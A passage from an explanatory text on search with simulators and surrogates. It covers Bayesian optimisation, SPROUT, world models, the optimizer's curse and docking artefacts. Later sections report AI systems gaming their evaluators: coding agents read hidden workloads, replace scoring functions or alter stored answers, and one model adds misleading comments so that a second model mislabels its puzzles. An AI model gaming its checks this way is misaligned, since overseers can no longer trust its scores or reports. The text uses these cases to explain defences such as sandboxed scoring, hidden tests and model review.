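where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

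Suppose the best score so far is 10, and the surrogate predicts 9 ± 1 for one candidate and 9.8 ± 0.1 for another. For the candidate at 9 ± 1, z is −1 and

EI = −1 × 0.1587 + 1 × 0.2420 ≈ 0.083.

For the candidate at 9.8 ± 0.1, z is −2 and

EI = −0.2 × 0.0228 + 0.1 × 0.0540 ≈ 0.0008.

The program simulates the uncertain candidate despite its lower predicted score, because that candidate has a 16% chance of beating 10, possibly by a wide margin. The other candidate has a 2% chance and would almost certainly gain less than 0.1. Even a disappointing result reduces the uncertainty about similar designs.

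The rule depends on σ being realistic. If the surrogate had returned 9 ± 0.1 for the uncertain candidate, that candidate's expected improvement would have been practically zero and the search might never have tried it. Fitting the surrogate also becomes slow as results accumulate, because the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of results. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues note that Bayesian methods are popular for small systems but scale badly.

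In Fazliani and colleagues' comparison, Bayesian optimisation was among the best methods for a delta wing with two variables and among the weakest for the combat aircraft with 16. The number of variables may not fully explain this, since Bayesian optimisation also did well on an airliner problem with ten. Across the benchmark, the average correlation between the rankings of methods on different problems was 0.013, so a method that ranks first on one problem is hardly more likely than any other to rank first on another.

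### Filtering candidates through a funnel

The cheap model doesn't have to be a fitted one. An engineer with a detailed flow simulator often has a simpler physical model too, and can use the cheap models to decide which candidates reach the expensive one. This is multi-fidelity search, and its simplest form is a funnel:

| Stage | Candidates | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
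| Intermediate model | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Full simulator | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The funnel costs 14,000 units. Running all 1,000 candidates through the full simulator would cost 1,000,000, about 71 times as much.

The saving is worth little if the first stage discards the best design. How often that happens depends on the correlation between the cheap model's scores and the full simulator's. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the top 100 of 1,000 go through, the chances for the best candidate are approximately as follows:

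| Correlation with the full simulator | Chance that the best candidate survives the first stage |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0 | 10% |

A fairly crude filter can therefore work well if its errors are random, but they often aren't. Suppose the best candidate would score 95 in the full simulator because its flexible wing recovers energy from its own wake, but the simplified model treats every wing as rigid and gives it 60. The filter drops it, along with every other flexible design, and the search returns a rigid wing that scores 88. The ten full simulations at the end confirm that score, but they include no flexible wings, so they can't reveal that a better design was dropped.

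Engineers can look for such losses by sending some randomly chosen rejects to the next stage. If the fast model scores a tenth of its rejects far too low, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of those. In the funnel above, testing the sample would add only 600 units. The check works only if the intermediate model includes the effect that the fast one leaves out.

In 2000, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a more thorough method, which models the difference between the slow simulator and the fast one. It predicts the slow simulator's result as a constant times the fast simulator's result, plus a correction fitted to designs run on both. If the fast simulator gets the general pattern right, the correction may vary smoothly and need only a few slow runs to fit.

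*Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (Kannan, Papalexakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network could help in detector design without predicting the light in an interferometer precisely, because just identifying poor designs would let a search skip large parts of the space. The speed-up of 815 times reported in the abstract is roughly the ratio to SIS, the slower of two conventional programs. The network was about 160 times faster than Finesse, the simulator used in the original detector search, taking 0.018 seconds instead of 2.9. A complete short optimisation was only about three times faster, at 54 seconds instead of 171, because the program had to convert each Finesse model into the network's format.

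### A neural network in place of Finesse

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues gave a surrogate a much larger role. Their program, SPROUT, uses the same kind of grid template as the original search, with 29, 85 or 169 adjustable numbers depending on its size. Its neural network takes those numbers and predicts the detector's sensitivity at 101 frequencies and the light power at each part. Changing one reflectivity can alter the sensitivity by several orders of magnitude, so the network learns the logarithms of these quantities.

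The training proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a million random designs, run Finesse on each, and train the network on the results. Fewer than 5% of these designs keep the light power within safe limits.
2. Start 200,000 searches from random designs and improve each by gradient descent through the network, for 16,384 steps.
3. Save five designs from different points in each search, which gives another million.
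4. Run Finesse on the saved designs, add the results to the training data and train the network further.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds of design.

If the network wrongly predicts that a design will be excellent, the search is likely to find that design, and Finesse then supplies the correct result for the next round of training. The new data therefore come from the regions that the search visits, which random designs would rarely reach. Even before the first retraining, the search found valid designs far better than any in the network's training data.

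Most of the network's speed advantage over Finesse comes from computing gradients faster. On the largest grid, Finesse needs 170 runs of about 1.2 seconds each to estimate the gradient for one design, so each step takes more than three minutes. The network computes a step for 20,000 designs in under 0.3 seconds on one GPU.

The table compares SPROUT with five days of direct optimisation in Finesse from 256 random starting designs. The scores are average strain noise, so lower is better, and all come from Finesse rather than the network.

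| Adjustable numbers | Best direct result, after 5 days | Best SPROUT result | Total time for SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.25 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.07 × 10⁻²³ | 9 hours |
| 85 | 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.56 × 10⁻²⁴ | 16 hours |
| 169 | 1.68 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.92 × 10⁻²⁴ | 26 hours |

On the largest grid, SPROUT's best design had about 1/200 of the noise of the direct search's best. SPROUT took a little over seven hours to reach 10⁻²², which the direct search never reached. On the smallest grid, the direct search's best design was better by a factor of almost five. The middle row is doubtful, because the same table in the paper lists the direct search as passing 10⁻²² after 90 hours, which is impossible if its best result was 2.85 × 10⁻²¹.

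SPROUT had two advantages in the comparison. It used several GPUs in addition to the processors that both methods shared, and the other method had to estimate derivatives from repeated Finesse runs. A differentiable version of Finesse would remove much of the second advantage. SPROUT did use far fewer Finesse runs, 6.6 million instead of 95 million on the largest grid. However, its designs do not improve on LIGO. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed the type and orientation of the parts to keep the test simple, and they say that competing with the best detectors would need other components and layouts.

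### Learned simulators for shape design

A surrogate that predicts only a final score works for only one objective. A learned simulator instead predicts how the physical state changes from one step to the next, so the same model can serve several objectives. Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022). Their model represents water as particles, and a neural network predicts each particle's next movement from nearby particles and surfaces. Because the network is differentiable, the program can compute how a small change in a surface affects where the water ends up, even 300 steps later.

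They trained the model on simulations of water falling onto one to four straight ramps, then used it to design curved scoops and mazes of up to 36 rotating pieces. In the original simulator, these designs scored 4 to 38% higher than designs from a sampling search that had used that simulator throughout. Searching with an approximate model that provided derivatives therefore worked better than searching with the exact simulator, which didn't provide them. The gap widened as they added adjustable parts.

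These designs look nothing like the training scenes. Allen and colleagues suspect that the model still worked on them because it had learned local collision rules. A curved scoop is new as a whole, but each drop of water touches only a short piece of it, which is much like a piece of ramp. A model that predicts a score from the whole shape lacks this advantage. However, design quality began to fall when simulations ran longer than about 225 steps.

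For a wing section, accuracy matters more, because small errors in pressure can cause large errors in lift and drag. The team trained models on 10,000 randomly altered wings and asked for the lowest drag at the same lift. They then measured each result in the original flow simulator:

| Method | Drag coefficient | Time to find the design |
|---|---|---|
| One learned model | 0.01919 | 21 seconds, one GPU |
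| Five learned models, averaged | 0.01898 | 62 seconds, one GPU |
| Specialised solver (DAFoam) | 0.01902 | 1,021 seconds, eight cores |

The single model's wing has 0.9% more drag than the solver's and a slightly rounder front. The five-model version's wing has 0.2% less drag than the solver's, but that difference is too small to show that it is better, especially since the objective allowed slight changes in lift, with a penalty. The times also leave out the 10,000 training simulations, so the solver is the better choice for an engineer who needs only one wing.

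### Errors on the designs that a search selects

Developers usually measure a surrogate's accuracy on designs similar to its training data, but a search tends to move away from those designs. When a design has many adjustable numbers, most of the search space lies outside the range of the training data. For example, if the training data cover the middle 80% of the range of each of 20 numbers, they cover only about 1% of the possible combinations, because 0.8²⁰ is about 0.01.

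NeuralFoil, a surrogate for wing sections, has an average drag error as low as 0.37% when air flows smoothly along the wing. When Fazliani and colleagues used it to maximise the ratio of lift to drag, its prediction of that ratio was off by about 9% for the best design and by up to 18% for some other candidates. Part of the increase comes from dividing lift by drag when both predictions contain errors. The rest is probably because the search moved towards the edge of the surrogate's range, where it is least reliable. On a different task, which averaged drag over several flight conditions, the error on the best designs was at most 2.67%.

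Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, found a larger error with cars. They optimised cars until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag, then ran 20 from each optimisation method through a full flow simulation. The true reductions they report are between 17 and 21%. They attribute part of the gap to the surrogate leaving out friction between the air and the car's surface. For that alone to explain a fall from 30% to 17%, friction would have to make up about 40% of a car's drag. They call friction negligible for cars in the same paper, so most of the gap is probably error in the surrogate's prediction of pressure drag.

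A surrogate can also underestimate how much a design improves. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) starts from a saloon car unlike those in its surrogate's original training data, and adapts the surrogate to it before searching. The chosen design had a predicted drag coefficient of 0.2599, compared with 0.2541 in the full simulation. Its drag was therefore 7.4% lower than the original car's, rather than the predicted 5.3%. This is only one car, but it suggests that a surrogate can be useful on an unfamiliar family of designs after some extra training.

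Surrogates are harder to use in structural searches because the parts and connections change too. Kannan and colleagues trained their network on a simple cavity with two mirrors and found that its errors became unbounded on a more complex layout modelled on LIGO. Adding 4,000 examples of the complex layout to 20,000 of the simple one made the network about as accurate on the complex layout as a network trained only on that layout. The error stayed much larger on a third layout that was absent from all the training data, which is a recurring problem for searches that invent layouts.

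### Limiting and correcting the errors

One remedy is to use an ensemble of surrogates trained on different parts of the data. Averaging their predictions cancels some of their errors, as in the wing test. If their predictions for a candidate differ, the search can lower the candidate's score or send it to the full simulator. But surrogates with the same flaw can agree and still be wrong. In the lamp example, the three lines through different pairs of the first results predict 27, 33 and 41 for an arm 9 millimetres thick. The spread is a sign that the predictions may be wrong, but even the lowest is 42 points too high.

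A trust region restricts how far the search can move before it has to consult the simulator. After each move, the program calculates

r = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

If r is close to 1, the surrogate is predicting well and the program widens the region. If r is small or negative, the program shrinks the region and refits the surrogate. Suppose the lamp search starts at 3 millimetres and may move only 1 millimetre at a time. The line predicts a gain of 4 points from moving to 4 millimetres, but the simulator shows a gain of 1, so r is 0.25. The program would keep the better arm but not widen the region. The 1-millimetre limit would also have stopped it from jumping straight to 9 millimetres. A search that moves the region step by step can still end up far from its starting point, though it may miss a good design that lies beyond a range of bad ones.

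Seiler and colleagues use a different restriction. Their program alternates between steps that reduce the predicted drag and steps that pull the shape back towards realistic cars, using a second network trained on existing ones. The surrogate's average error in drag coefficient on the finished designs was 0.041, a modest improvement on the 0.048 from plain gradient descent, but the cars looked far better. Other methods produced smooth blobs with no separate wheels. The surrogate was right that these shapes had less drag, and the full simulator confirmed a slight reduction, but the objective did not require a usable car. The restriction also favours shapes that resemble existing cars, which makes it less suitable for finding unforeseen designs.

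The most dependable check on a surrogate is to run the full simulator on the final designs. In *CANTO* (2026), which optimises simplified car bodies with a surrogate trained on 400 simulations, each recheck uses about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps, which is too slow for every candidate but manageable for a few. Rechecking can't recover good designs that the surrogate rejected earlier, and it isn't always possible. Fazliani and colleagues could not recheck their optimised passenger cars, many of which had implausibly drooping rears, because the training simulations came from commercial software under a restricted licence.

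Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, use both models in each evaluation. Their surrogate predicts the airflow around a wing section, and a conventional solver starts from that prediction and corrects it until the flow equations balance. A poor prediction therefore mainly adds computing time instead of producing a wrong answer. In a practical wing optimisation, each generation ran 15.5 times faster than with the conventional solver alone. A surrogate on its own can give thousandfold speed-ups, but the combined method is often the better choice for a search that deliberately goes beyond familiar designs.

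### World models

Reinforcement learning can use a surrogate too. A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience how an environment responds to actions, often by predicting the next camera image. A policy can then train inside the model, without a physics program or a real robot. This is attractive for tasks such as handling cloth, which are easier to record than to simulate. However, a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, which *RENEW* (2026) calls the central vulnerability of the approach.

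In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player survives by dodging. They then trained an agent inside the model. In one version, the agent exploited an error in the model by learning to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly worse than random movement. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on any one error. With the best setting, the agent survived for 918 time steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Too much randomness made it worse again.

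The problem grows with the length of the imagined run, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step has a 1% chance of a serious error, a 50-step run has a 61% chance of containing none, and a 300-step run has a 5% chance. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in imagined video, reports that long runs can show a success where the real attempt would have failed. It starts many runs just before an important moment, such as a grasp, so that the model has fewer steps in which to make errors. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses a second model to estimate how unrealistic each imagined run is, and uses that estimate in training. A policy might eventually learn to exploit errors in the second model as well.

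Two other recent systems correct the world model with data from the policy that exploited its errors, much as SPROUT retrains on its own designs. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm had to move a cube, and one world model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. A better search could not fix this, because missing the cube led to success in the model. The researchers ran the trained planner in the test environment, added its failures to the training data and retrained both the model and the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4 to 88.6% with that world model, and from 66.6 to 84.8% with another. The test environment was also a physics simulator, so these figures do not measure success on a real arm.

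*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes the same repair on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy had learned to exploit an error in the model, in which the box jumped into the robot's grasp when the robot raised its hand into a lifting pose. The researchers had the real robot try this, recorded what happened and retrained the model, which corrected the error. This is an easy way to collect the missing data for a light box, but it would be a poor way to correct a model of a fast car or a chemical plant, where trying the exploit could be dangerous.

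World models can still be good enough to learn from. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Dreamer 4 had learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising only in a world model built from recorded play. The task takes thousands of actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that policies trained using a world model's derivatives can learn very efficiently but are more vulnerable to the model's errors.

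*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a better model could remove the problem. It calls a world model exploitable if the model's errors reverse the ranking of two policies. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and derives a time horizon within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. The proof shows that such reversals exist, but they harm a search only if it ends up choosing the worse policy.

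## Why strong search selects the simulator's errors

A candidate can earn a high score by being good or by benefiting from an error in the evaluator, and the top-scoring candidate has usually done some of both. This happens even if the errors average out to zero over all candidates, because picking the highest score favors candidates whose errors raised their scores. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is one reason the winning policy's simulated score tends to overestimate its real performance.

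### How much of the winning score is real

Suppose that a candidate's score is s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the evaluator's error. Count both from the average candidate, so that each has a mean of zero, and assume that they are independent and follow normal distributions. Among candidates that score s, the frequency of quality q is then proportional to

exp(−q² / 2 var(q)) × exp(−(s − q)² / 2 var(e)).

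The first factor shrinks as the quality becomes more exceptional, and the second shrinks as the error does. Their product peaks where q/var(q) = (s − q)/var(e). Solving for q gives

q = s × var(q) / (var(q) + var(e)).

The curve is symmetric about its peak, so this is also the average quality of candidates with that score. If the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for error, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so on average a fifth of the winner's lead over an ordinary candidate is error. The table shows average results for searches that sample candidates at random.

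| Candidates tested | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | Winner's quality with no evaluator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 4.86 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.80 | 5.44 | 1.36 | 6.09 |

More search still finds better candidates here, although their scores overstate their true value by more. At every search size, the winner is about 89% as good as the candidate a perfect evaluator would have picked. Larger errors reduce the benefit of searching more but don't eliminate it. With an error standard deviation of 2, the top scorer among a million candidates scores 10.9 and has a true value of only 2.2, but that is still better than the 1.4 for the top scorer among 1,000.

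### When more search stops helping

Many simulators make small errors on most candidates and large errors on a few. Suppose the evaluator above also wrongly adds 8 points to the score of one candidate in 100,000, regardless of its quality. Such a candidate, called an artefact, outscores almost any candidate without this error.

| Candidates tested | Winner's quality without artefacts | Winner's quality with artefacts |
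|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.87 |
| 100,000 | 3.92 | 1.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.34 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.44 | 3.45 |

A search of 1,000 candidates will probably include no artefacts. A search of a million will include about ten, and its winner will be the best of those ten, so it will be hardly better than the winner of a ten-candidate search. Quality rises again in larger searches because there are more artefacts to choose from, but a search of a billion candidates does only as well as a search of 10,000 would without artefacts.

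Even that recovery depends on every artefact having the same bonus. Suppose instead that errors have no upper limit and that an error ten times as large is only 1,000 times rarer. If one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 5, one in a million has an error above 50, so the best of a million typically scores around 50. That score could come from a quality of 4 and an error of 46, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 50. A quality of 4 is about 3,000 times rarer than a quality of 0, but an error of 46 is only 1.4 times as common as one of 50. The winner is therefore almost certainly a candidate of ordinary quality with a very large error.

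In general, if the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ and quality is normal, the expected quality of a candidate with a very high score s is approximately

(a + 1) var(q) / s.

In this example a is 3, so a score of 50 implies a quality of about 0.08 and a score of 500 about 0.008. Beyond a certain point, a higher score implies lower quality. Here the errors have a heavier tail than quality does. If quality had the heavier tail, the very highest scores would mostly be real. An engineer rarely knows which case applies, because the errors that matter are too rare to appear in an ordinary accuracy test. A test on 1,000 random candidates would have a 99% chance of missing every artefact in the table.

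### Docking billions of molecules

Drug researchers have searched far enough to see these effects and have tested many of the top-scoring molecules in the laboratory. A docking program fits a virtual molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores how tightly the molecule should bind. Traditional laboratory screening can test about 2 million compounds, according to *vScreenML v2.0*, but chemical suppliers' catalogues now offer close to 100 billion made to order, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*. Researchers typically examine only the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a docked library, and 0.001% of 100 billion is still a million molecules.

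*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* compares a library of 3 million molecules with others of up to 3 billion. The best docking scores improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. If the scores were normally distributed, the gains would shrink, as they do in the first table, so docking scores have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Some of the molecules in that tail are artefacts, which score well because of a flaw in the scoring function but don't bind. The number of artefacts grew with the library, and the flaw responsible varied from protein to protein.

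Practical Fragments (2024), a blog about drug discovery, explains that these rare molecules can make up an increasingly large fraction of the hits as screens grow. This happens because a laboratory tests only a short list of the top-ranked molecules. Suppose the list has 100 places and one molecule in ten million is an artefact that outranks every real binder. A library of 3 million molecules will probably contain no artefacts. A library of 138 million will contain about 14, and a library of 2.6 billion will contain about 260, enough to fill the list.

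Laboratory results so far favour large libraries. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review, describes a screen of 138 million molecules against the dopamine D4 receptor, in which 24% of the tested molecules bound. The proportion fell almost steadily as the docking score got worse, so even near the top of the list, molecules with better scores were more likely to bind. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares screens of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules. The larger screen produced about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and its hits bound more tightly. Several of its hits also switched the receptor on or off, which none from the smaller library did.

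Researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller cannabinoid screen, too few for a reliable hit rate. Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, has since made a stronger comparison on AmpC, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. The group tested 44 molecules from a screen of 99 million and 1,521 from a screen of 1.7 billion, and the hit rate was roughly twice as high for the larger screen.

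Docking also has an advantage over many other searches because real binders are common. The D4 results suggest that one molecule in 873 binds well enough to be a useful starting point, or about 158,000 molecules in that library. A laboratory needs only a few binders and can test hundreds of molecules, so it can tolerate some artefacts on its list, unlike physicists who can build only one detector.

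Shoichet's group and its collaborators also tested a filter for artefacts in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024). They rescored top-ranked molecules with slower methods that calculate binding differently, since two methods are unlikely to overrate the same molecule. On nine proteins with known results, the filter lowered the ranking of molecules that don't bind and had little effect on those that do. They then tested 128 high-ranking molecules on the enzyme AmpC. None of the 39 that the filter had flagged detectably inhibited it, while 57% of the other 89 did. The test doesn't show what share of an unfiltered list is artefacts, because the group chose how many flagged and unflagged molecules to include.

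Chemists also use two filters that take less work. One is inspecting the top molecules by eye, which in the D4 study led to more potent hits but not a higher hit rate. The other is a trained classifier such as vScreenML, which, like any other surrogate, can fail on molecules unlike those in its training data.

A benchmark can hide the problem while developers are tuning a scoring function. Benchmarks usually test whether the function ranks known binders above decoys, molecules that resemble the binders in weight and charge but presumably don't bind. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks*, warn that tuning for this test alone can create false confidence, since a real library contains many molecules unlike the decoys. A function that overrates strongly charged molecules could pass, because the decoys have the same charges as the binders. Adding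 decoys with extreme charges reduces this risk.

### Four causes of exploits

An exploit is the same kind of artefact, produced by a search that improves its candidates step by step. Such a search reaches one in far fewer trials because it keeps a candidate that benefits slightly from an error, then tries variations that benefit more.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, from more than 50 researchers. A 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues covers more of AI. The exploits in the two collections have four main causes, though some exploits have more than one.

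Some exploits come from numerical errors. Lehman and colleagues describe Robert Feldt's search for a program to stop landing aircraft with a cable. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft. Some programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These programs received perfect scores, although they would have wrecked a real aircraft. The later collection includes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams were trained to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

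A missing constraint can allow a design that works in the simulator but nobody would build. In the earlier collection, a search for better lens systems produced an excellent one with one lens more than 20 metres thick. Dharna and colleagues give an example from a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. A controller kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to use that controller again.

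In other cases the simulated events are physically possible, but the score rewards the wrong ones. When Karl Sims rewarded his simulated creatures for speed, some evolved into tall, stiff towers that moved fast for a moment by falling over. A reinforcement learning agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners found three targets that kept reappearing in a lagoon. It circled there hitting them for the whole race and, without finishing, scored on average 20% more than human players.

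The fourth cause is that candidates can access the scoring code or the data it uses. In an older case, a program-repair system compared each candidate's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted that file and produced no output, so the comparison found no difference. DeepMind's FunSearch produced code that located the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

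Stronger search can also find exploits that weaker search has missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Researchers gave an agent extra rewards based on a language model's judgment of what counts as progress, and its success rate reached an unprecedented 40%. But the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed appearance at random, and the evaluator recorded a success whenever one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit in the same environment, but that was weak evidence that the evaluator was sound.

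### Evaluator flaws in program search

The fourth cause is especially likely to affect searches that use language models to write programs, because each candidate is code that runs on the evaluator's computer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found several flaws in evaluators they had taken from earlier work. The table compares the inflated scores with valid ones on the same tasks.

| Task | What the candidate did | Inflated score | Honest score |
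|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from a signal | Returned two samples instead of the full signal | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Removing noise from a signal | Replaced a function that the scorer uses | 200,000,000 | 0.795 |
| Reordering a table | Discarded the data and repeated one row | 0.994 | 0.737 |
| Balancing load across GPUs | Read the hidden future workloads | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Balancing load across GPUs | Used answers copied from earlier runs | 0.201 | 0.153 |

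The figures for load balancing use two different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row. The last exploit took several steps. The evaluator replayed the same workloads every time and returned whatever a program printed. Some candidates printed the workloads, and later ones contained the answers. The resulting 31% gain could easily pass for a real improvement, unlike a score of 200 million.

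The researchers now run each candidate in a separate process and pass only its proposed solution to the scorer, which checks the solution's size and contents before grading it. This adds relatively little overhead and, unlike searching the code for suspicious words, doesn't require guessing what the next exploit will look like. A blocklist of such words had failed to protect the workload file because a program can assemble the file's name from pieces.

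Secure scoring code can still contain a bad formula. In the noise-removal task, the score rewards smoothness so strongly that the true signal scores only 0.727. With the corrected evaluator, all five systems in the comparison scored higher, from 0.729 to 0.795. A higher score on this task is therefore poor evidence of a better reconstruction. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the formula so their results would remain comparable with earlier ones.

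*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) measured how often exploits appear when coding agents write programs to pack 26 circles in a square. A second model reviewed each program and flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of those by GPT-5.2-Codex in two versions of the set-up, but none by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Without a reviewer, the stronger model's best raw score was above 10 billion, although the true maximum is below 3.

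They conclude from this that more capable models produce more exploits. Their data support this for one pair of models on one task, with two runs per setting. The smaller model was also the reviewer, so it may have missed some of its own exploits. However, its scores without a reviewer were all possible, which suggests that it really did produce fewer exploits.

### Penalties and restrictions

When engineers know what a simulator leaves out, they can add a penalty, as the detector team did for excessive laser power. They can also remove an option, which is safer because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. The tokamak team took the misused coils away from the controller and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain.

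The main drawback of restrictions is that someone has to notice each omission first. In the hide-and-seek project, the hiders' first trick was to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised players for leaving it. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and slide it across the floor, because the simulator let players propel themselves without touching the ground. Restrictions can also exclude good designs.

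A more general penalty reduces the score of any candidate whose error is likely to be large. Suppose A scores 4 and B scores 5, with error standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the formula for the winner's expected quality gives 3.2 for A and 2.5 for B, so the search should prefer A. Applying the same reduction to every candidate would make the forecasts more accurate but leave the ranking unchanged, so the method depends on knowing where the simulator is unreliable.

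### Finer sampling

An evaluator that checks a design at only a few points leaves gaps between them. The detector search produced useless narrow resonances at the tested frequencies until the team used 100 points. A test can also be too short. In a case from Dharna and colleagues' collection, Bird and Layzell evolved real circuits to produce a steady 25 kHz signal, but the evaluator recorded only two milliseconds of output. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, which were stable for just that long. A longer recording would probably have exposed the problem.

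If each point needs its own calculation, doubling the number of points doubles the computing. Choosing new random points for each round often takes less computing. Suppose a detector has 100 resonances that each cover a hundred-thousandth of the frequency band. All 100 test points on a fixed grid can fall on a resonance, but there is only about a 10% chance that even one of 100 random points does. Random points make the scores noisier, so the search should use the same ones for every candidate within a round. Robotics researchers do something similar when they vary the simulated physics during training.

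### A second simulator

If a second evaluator's errors are the same size as the first's and independent of them, averaging the two scores halves the error variance. In the normal example, the share of the winner's score that is real rises from 0.8 to 0.89. A second evaluator helps much more against rare artefacts. If each evaluator independently overrates one candidate in 100,000, both overrate only one in ten billion.

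The AmpC test is the best evidence in this section that a second method can work, but the second method is usually slow. Docking a molecule takes about a second, while the most detailed rescoring method, which simulates the motion of the surrounding atoms, can take hours, so researchers rescore only the top-ranked molecules.

The bigger difficulty is finding a method whose errors are independent. Two flow simulators that leave out the same force can agree and both be wrong, as can two surrogates with a shared flaw. The check also weakens if engineers use both simulators in the search, because the search can then select candidates that benefit from errors in both. It is better to keep one simulator out of the search and use it only on the finalists.

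### Hidden tests

A hidden test scores the finished candidate on inputs that the search never used. In the normal example, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 3.62 on average during the search. If the new test's errors are independent of the old ones, the same candidate averages 2.90 on the new test, which is its true quality. The test shows that the search overstated the winner's quality, but it doesn't provide a better candidate. Hidden inputs are good at catching a program that has memorised its test cases, but they can't reveal missing physics if the same simulator produces the new results, because those results contain the same errors.

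Secrecy also slows the search. After finding the leaks, Farahbakhsh and colleagues replaced the private data with an empty directory and stopped returning printed output and error messages to the agent. Without the error messages, the agent probably submits more programs that fail. The test has to stay hidden from the developers too. If they try 50 finalists on it and keep the best, they are running a second search, and the winner's score is again partly due to luck.

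A candidate may also behave differently during a test if the test's inputs differ from those in normal operation. Claus Wilke and colleagues studied self-copying programs and wanted to prevent any mutation that sped up copying. They tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Using the same kind of inputs in tests and in normal operation would have made this harder.

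### Review by another model

A language model can read a program and judge whether it solves the task, which may catch exploits that no fixed rule anticipates. Ishibashi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that review improved the results of their stronger model. The best valid packing had a total radius of 2.63599 with or without review. When agents could consult records of earlier attempts, the reviewed runs did slightly worse, at 2.63110. For the runs without a reviewer, the researchers discarded every score above 3.

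That rule was sufficient because the task has a known limit. Circles that fit in a unit square without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, so the radii of 26 such circles add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must be an exploit. Such limits take almost no computation to check, and engineers can often derive them from the conservation of energy or another basic law. They don't catch an exploit that produces a believable score, but review by a model might.

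Reviewing every program used part of a fixed token budget, so the stronger model produced 338 programs instead of 452. For the smaller model, which had no flagged exploits, the best result fell from 2.63586 to 2.62721. These differences come from only two runs per setting, but they suggest that reviewing only the highest-scoring programs would be more efficient.

The reviewer is another evaluator with its own errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments to simple puzzles that described them as requiring advanced skills, and the second labelled them accordingly. The developers fixed this by removing the comments before labelling. In another project, a search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely also found prompts that made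 the judge score safe responses as unsafe. The developers replaced the judge's scores with direct comparisons between responses, which were harder to exploit.

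## When the simulated goal differs from the real one

Even a thorough search can return the wrong design if the simulator predicts a quantity wrongly, such as how long a server takes to answer. This can also happen when the simulator predicts that quantity well but people want something else, such as low running costs. Better measurements can correct a prediction error but not a wrong objective.

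### When a prediction error changes the choice

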